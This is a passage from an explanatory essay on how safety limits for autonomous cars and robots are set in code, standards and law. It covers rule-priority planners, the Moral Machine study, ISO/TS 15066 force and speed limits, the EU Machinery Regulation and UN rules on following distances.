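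Whether it is safer for a car to stop where it is or pull over depends on the situation. After the Cruise collision, the car should have stayed still because a person was underneath it. On a freeway, a car that can still move should usually try to reach the shoulder. A developer can write a separate fallback for each kind of road, but the car still has to check for people around and beneath it, and both fallbacks will sometimes apply at once.

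### Crossing a solid line

When a car can't keep every rule, the developer has to decide which one gives way. Suppose a delivery van has parked in the car's lane on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, and another car is approaching from the opposite direction. The developer wants at least one metre of clearance from other vehicles. These are the car's options:

| Plan | Clearance shortfall | Still blocked? | Time over the line |
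|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 m | Yes | 0 s |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.7 m | No | 0 s |
| Cross the line at once | 0.6 m | No | 6 s |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then cross | 0 m | No | 6 s |

If clearance ranks first, getting past the van second and the solid line third, the car picks the last plan and crosses the line. Two of the other plans leave too little clearance, and waiting behind the van leaves the car stuck. If clearance still ranks first but the line ranks above getting past, the car waits until the van leaves. If the line ranks first and clearance last, the car passes with 30 centimetres to spare, which is too little room if the van's driver opens the door.

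The first ranking gives a reasonable result here, and the law may allow it. The Highway Code, for instance, lets British drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear. A developer who wrote "never cross a solid line" would omit this exception.

But the same ranking could make the car pull out past a queue at a red light, because the cars in the queue are stationary too. The developer has to define "blocked" to cover the van but not the queue, and the car has to tell them apart. Ranking the rules doesn't remove the problem the Waymo car had in Austin.

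Planners that work this way predate rulebooks. *Least-Violating Control Strategy Synthesis with Safety Rules* (Tumova, Hall and colleagues, 2013) studies tasks that a robot can't complete without temporarily breaking a rule. Its algorithm finds a plan that reaches the goal and breaks only the lowest-priority rules, for the shortest possible time, which is called minimum-violation planning. Because the car has to reach its goal, it can't keep all the rules by waiting behind the van forever.

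The rulebooks that Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019 are more flexible because they can leave two rules unranked. Suppose a rulebook doesn't rank smooth braking against keeping close to the centre of the lane. If two plans are equal except that one brakes more smoothly and the other is better centred, neither counts as better. The developer could let passengers' preferences decide between them without letting those preferences affect clearance.

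Censi and colleagues also define ways to refine a rulebook, by ranking rules that were unranked, merging rules of equal rank, or adding new rules at the bottom. A regulator could therefore fix the highest-priority rules and their order, and leave the rest to manufacturers.

People's preferences can also help test a ranking of rules. For *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Motional, the successor to nuTonomy, where rulebooks began, asked people to compare different ways of driving through 92 traffic scenarios. They then checked how well a handwritten rulebook of 14 driving rules predicted the answers. Models trained on the answers predicted them somewhat better, but the rulebook came reasonably close and was easier to inspect. The disagreements pointed to rules that the researchers could improve or add. This seems a good use of preferences because the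 crowd may be right about how long to wait behind a van but wrong about clearance, and an engineer reviews each disagreement before anything changes.

Researchers are still developing these planners, as in the 2026 studies of risk-aware rulebooks and of weights that reproduce a strict order. It is less clear how far robotaxi companies use them. Waymo's recall reports describe changes in what its software "prioritizes", but not whether the software follows a written order, adds up weighted penalties or learned its priorities from data.

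Those reports do show what a wrong order can do. In May, Waymo's cars may have driven between cones partly because they gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard. Under a strict order, a higher-ranked hazard outweighs a clear row of cones even if the hazard is slight or detected by mistake. Developers should therefore test a ranking with false detections as well as real ones, especially for the highest-ranked hazard.

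### Ranking rules without ranking people

If a car can rank rules, it could in principle rank the people it might hit. The best-known attempt to find out what the public would want is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose which of two groups would die when a driverless car's brakes failed. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

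The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to favour people who were crossing legally and people of higher social status. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. This preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, so a car that followed local opinion would treat an old person differently depending on where it was driving.

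Germany's government had already received the opposite advice in 2017, when an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Under these rules, cars should protect people before animals and property, as the Moral Machine's visitors also preferred. But when an accident is unavoidable, the commission prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, although it says that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. The limit of that permission is unclear, because a car that swerves away from five people towards one reduces the number of injuries but also sacrifices someone who was not in danger.

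Awad and colleagues think policymakers should know what the public prefers, if only to anticipate objections to their rules, but they don't argue that a popular vote should settle the matter. Anticipating objections is a fair reason to collect these preferences but a poor reason to train a car on them, because old people have the most to lose from a preference for the young, and a majority can outvote them.

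The Moral Machine also required visitors to pick one group or the other, so they could not ask the car to ignore age or status. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) offered people the option of treating everyone equally, and most chose it. The Moral Machine's results may therefore show how people choose when forced to, more than how they want cars to behave. Similarly, a developer who trains a reward model on forced choices can teach it a firm preference based on answers from people who would rather not have chosen.

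Actual emergencies rarely look like the Moral Machine's dilemmas. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her. Shepardson reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before the impact. A car at 6 mph has about an eighth of the kinetic energy it has at 17. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. The useful questions are whether the car should have been going more slowly past a school and whether it could have braked sooner. Answering them doesn't require deciding whose life is worth more.

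A rulebook can satisfy the German prohibition with one rule against hitting people that measures a violation by the likely force of the impact, not by who the victim is. The car may still use age to prevent a crash, for example by slowing down for a child beside the road, who is more likely than an adult to run into the road.

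## Which limits do law and standards already fix?

Laws and technical standards already set some of the limits on robots and automated cars, including how hard a robot may press on a worker's hand and how closely an automated car may follow another. These limits can be numbers, rules of conduct such as obeying traffic law, or required overall results such as driving at least as safely as a careful person.

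A standard is a technical document that experts agree on through a body such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. Following one is usually voluntary, but it can be the easiest way for a manufacturer to show that a product complies with the law.

### How hard a robot may press

In February 2025 ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the new edition includes the contents of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work beside people without a fence. Since 7 September 2026, EU law has presumed that a robot built to the new edition meets the safety requirements it covers.

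ISO/TS 15066 sets a maximum force for each part of the body. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists 65 newtons for the face and 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, for both the hand and the chest. The standard allows more force in a brief impact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a limit of 280 newtons for the back of the hand during the first half second. Separate pressure limits cover sharp edges, which can injure someone at a low force.

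The limits are based on measurements of pain. Han, Park and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* that the specification's impact limits came from surveys of earlier research. To add new measurements, they swung a metal weight on a pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men. They started at 0.8 metres per second and raised the speed in small steps until each man reported pain.

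Researchers usually use such results to set the limit at the third quartile, the force at which three-quarters of the volunteers have already felt pain. A robot that reaches this limit will therefore hurt most people slightly. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that the ISO/TS 15066 limits lay between the point where pain began and the most that volunteers could bear. Even at that maximum, very few had minor bruises.

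Han and colleagues' volunteers were all men aged 19 to 32 with no chronic illnesses. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) also tested only men, 90 in total. These tests give little evidence about what would hurt a child or a frail old person.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot has to be moving slowly enough before a collision to limit the first peak of force. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that stopping when the robot feels the collision comes too late to reduce that peak by much.

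To find that speed, ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy of F²/2k, and a collision at speed v delivers ½μv². Setting the two equal gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here m_H is the mass of the body part and m_R is the effective mass of the robot, which the specification takes as half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. Suppose an arm has 20 kg of moving parts and carries 2 kg, so m_R is 12 kg. The sustained force limits then give these speeds:

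| Body part | Force limit | Mass | Stiffness | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.68 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.29 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 0.13 m/s |

The hand and the chest have the same force limit, but a robot arm may approach the hand more than twice as fast because the hand is light and moves when hit. For a brief impact, the force limit is 280 newtons, which doubles the speed limit for the hand to 1.35 m/s.

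If the hand is trapped against a table, it can't give way, so the calculation uses the robot's full 12 kg. The speed limit then depends on how engineers read the specification, a problem that *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) examines. On one reading, the 280-newton limit applies to the first half second of any contact, which allows the arm to move at 0.30 m/s. On another, it applies only when the person can pull away, so the limit for a trapped hand is 140 newtons and the arm may move at 0.15 m/s. IBF Solutions follows the second reading in its explanation of the new edition.

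Once someone has settled these questions, a safety filter can enforce the speed limit. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi cite work that does this with control barrier functions. The simplest version slows the robot even when nobody is near, so some systems measure the distance to the nearest person and apply the contact limits only at close range.

The standard also covers how reliable the enforcement must be. For work at reduced speed, the robot must have a function that holds it to 0.25 m/s or less. By default, that function must meet performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A learned policy that nearly always moves slowly would be very hard to verify to that level, which is a strong reason to put the limit in a separate component.

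### Robots that fall when the power goes off

An ordinary industrial arm is usually safest when it is stopped with its motors off, but a humanoid in that state falls over. BSI, the British standards body, points out that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover machines that must balance actively.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that balance on legs or wheels. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, according to ISO. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. The standard may therefore appear in mid-2028. It will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access.

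### What a machine may not learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, partly settles in law what machines may learn and what they must obey. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must set the limits of a machine's safety functions when they assess its risks. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create danger, even while the machine is learning.

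A robot could learn from workers where they like it to hold a part, but it could not learn to raise its own safe speed to suit their preference for finishing early.

The regulation adds rules for autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which must stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at any time. Manufacturers must also enable data on safety decisions to be recorded and keep the data for a year. According to a European Parliament summary, an independent body must assess any safety component that uses self-evolving machine learning.

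Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term might cover any policy produced by machine learning, or only one that keeps learning after sale. On the narrow reading, a robot with a fixed neural network would be exempt from the extra rules, although its behaviour could be just as hard to predict.

More detailed requirements for AI will come later. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved most of the EU's rules on high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The general safety requirements apply in the meantime. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect of the new requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

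### The following gap in law

The law already sets a minimum following gap for some automated cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The minimum gap is 1 second at 7 km/h and rises to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. Buses and heavier goods vehicles need 2.4 seconds at that speed.

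A car that brakes at 4 m/s² could obey this table and still hit the car in front. With the figures from the earlier example, the RSS formula requires it to keep a distance of 32.6 metres at 60 km/h, compared with 18.9 metres for a car that brakes at 6 m/s². The regulation therefore also requires the system to avoid a collision even if the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too close.

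For cut-ins, the regulation draws the line with another formula. The system must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is longer than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. If a van cuts in at 10 m/s below the car's speed, this comes to 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. That is the distance the car needs if it takes 0.35 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must still try to reduce the risk from closer cut-ins, but the regulation accepts that it may not avoid a crash.

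When another vehicle cuts in, the UN rule requires the car to restore its gap at the next opportunity, but without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. The first section's priority order put restoring the gap before comfort. The UN rule puts smooth traffic first because sudden braking can grow stronger as it passes back from car to car.

Above 60 km/h, the regulation gives no number and refers to national traffic rules, which can be hard to turn into code. Austria, for example, requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. oesterreich.gv.at's *Safety distance* lists a fine and a recorded offence for gaps between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, and loss of the licence for at least six months below 0.2. A developer who used 0.4 seconds as the minimum would avoid those penalties but leave most cars no realistic chance of stopping in time. The limit is the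 duty to be able to stop, and calculating the distance this requires depends on assumptions about braking.

IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering body IEEE in 2022, lists what a developer's safety model must assume about other road users in common traffic situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't set values for these assumptions, so two developers can both comply with it and still require different following distances.

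### As safe as a careful driver

The newest rules for automated driving rely less on numbers. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the relevant agreement on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

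The regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must make a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and monitor their cars on the road. The rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Some basic terms are still under discussion. In May, experts considered whether "other road users" should include animals, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

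Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same test. The UK government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles for judging whether a car drives as safely as a "careful and competent" person. They include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and keeping "safe margins" in bad weather. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers.

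The British draft sets no numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in crashes. The government argues that automated cars won't drive enough in Britain in the near future to show whether they meet one, and that crash figures would arrive too late for the decision to authorise a car. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the only test for authorisation, but they are weaker reasons not to set a target for later, when fleets are larger. The government must report on the cars' performance every year anyway.

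"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. But participants in the government's research found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, based on whether someone drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An examiner could apply that definition on a test drive, though a test drive is too short to reveal rare failures.

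### Which rules can go into code?

| Rule | Type | What code can enforce | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum force on a worker's hand | Number | A speed limit for the arm | Whether the arm could trap the hand |
| Following gap up to 60 km/h | Number | The minimum distance | Very little, if the sensors are right |
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Conduct | The edges of the space | What belongs to the task |
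| Obey national traffic rules | Conduct | Known speed limits and signals | Vague duties, exceptions and conflicts |
| Be as safe as a careful and competent driver | Outcome | No single check | Whether the evidence is good enough |

A developer can't build a filter that blocks every action a careful driver would avoid, because nobody has a complete formula for careful driving. An outcome standard lets a regulator judge the whole car, including its sensors, learned policy and fixed limits. The regulator can then catch failures that a numerical limit would miss, such as a car that keeps the right distance from the car ahead but doesn't notice a school bus.

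Numerical limits are easier to check than general terms. The developer, the regulator and a crash investigator can all check whether a car kept 26.7 metres behind another, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether it kept a "safe margin".

### What makers and users may still choose

Many choices within these limits are a matter of taste. A passenger may choose a gap of 2.5 seconds where the minimum is 1.6. A robot arm may move more slowly than its limit or approach from whichever side a worker prefers. The humanoid described earlier has an adjustable touch of 5 to 15 newtons, far below the 140 allowed on a hand, so users can choose how gentle it should be.

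However, regulations partly limit choices about comfort and pace. UN Regulation 157 requires lane-changing systems to aim for no more than 1 m/s² of extra sideways acceleration. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce operators' discomfort and psychological stress as far as possible, and one of its principles is to avoid letting the machine determine the pace of work. A factory owner's preference for a faster robot is therefore not enough to decide its speed if the people beside it have to keep up.

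### Learned policies in the home

The largest gaps concern household robots. ISO 10218-1 doesn't apply to consumer products (Genorma, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, 2025), and the draft standard for balancing robots also excludes homes. For these uses, ISO refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, which covers robots that assist people.

The Machinery Regulation protects consumers, but it excludes household appliances covered by EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. It doesn't define "household appliance", so it is unclear whether a humanoid robot that does the laundry would count as one.

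Where the regulation does apply, its rule about a "defined task" fits a factory arm better than a robot that follows spoken instructions. If a manufacturer defines the task as "household chores", the rule excludes very little, but listing every permitted chore would make the robot much less useful. It might work to define the task broadly but list objects and places that are off limits, such as knives when a child is in the room.

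The force and speed limits above wouldn't stop a robot from slowly and gently handing a toddler a knife. The Machinery Regulation's general duty to prevent hazardous situations would cover this, but the manufacturer would have to work out how to meet that duty.
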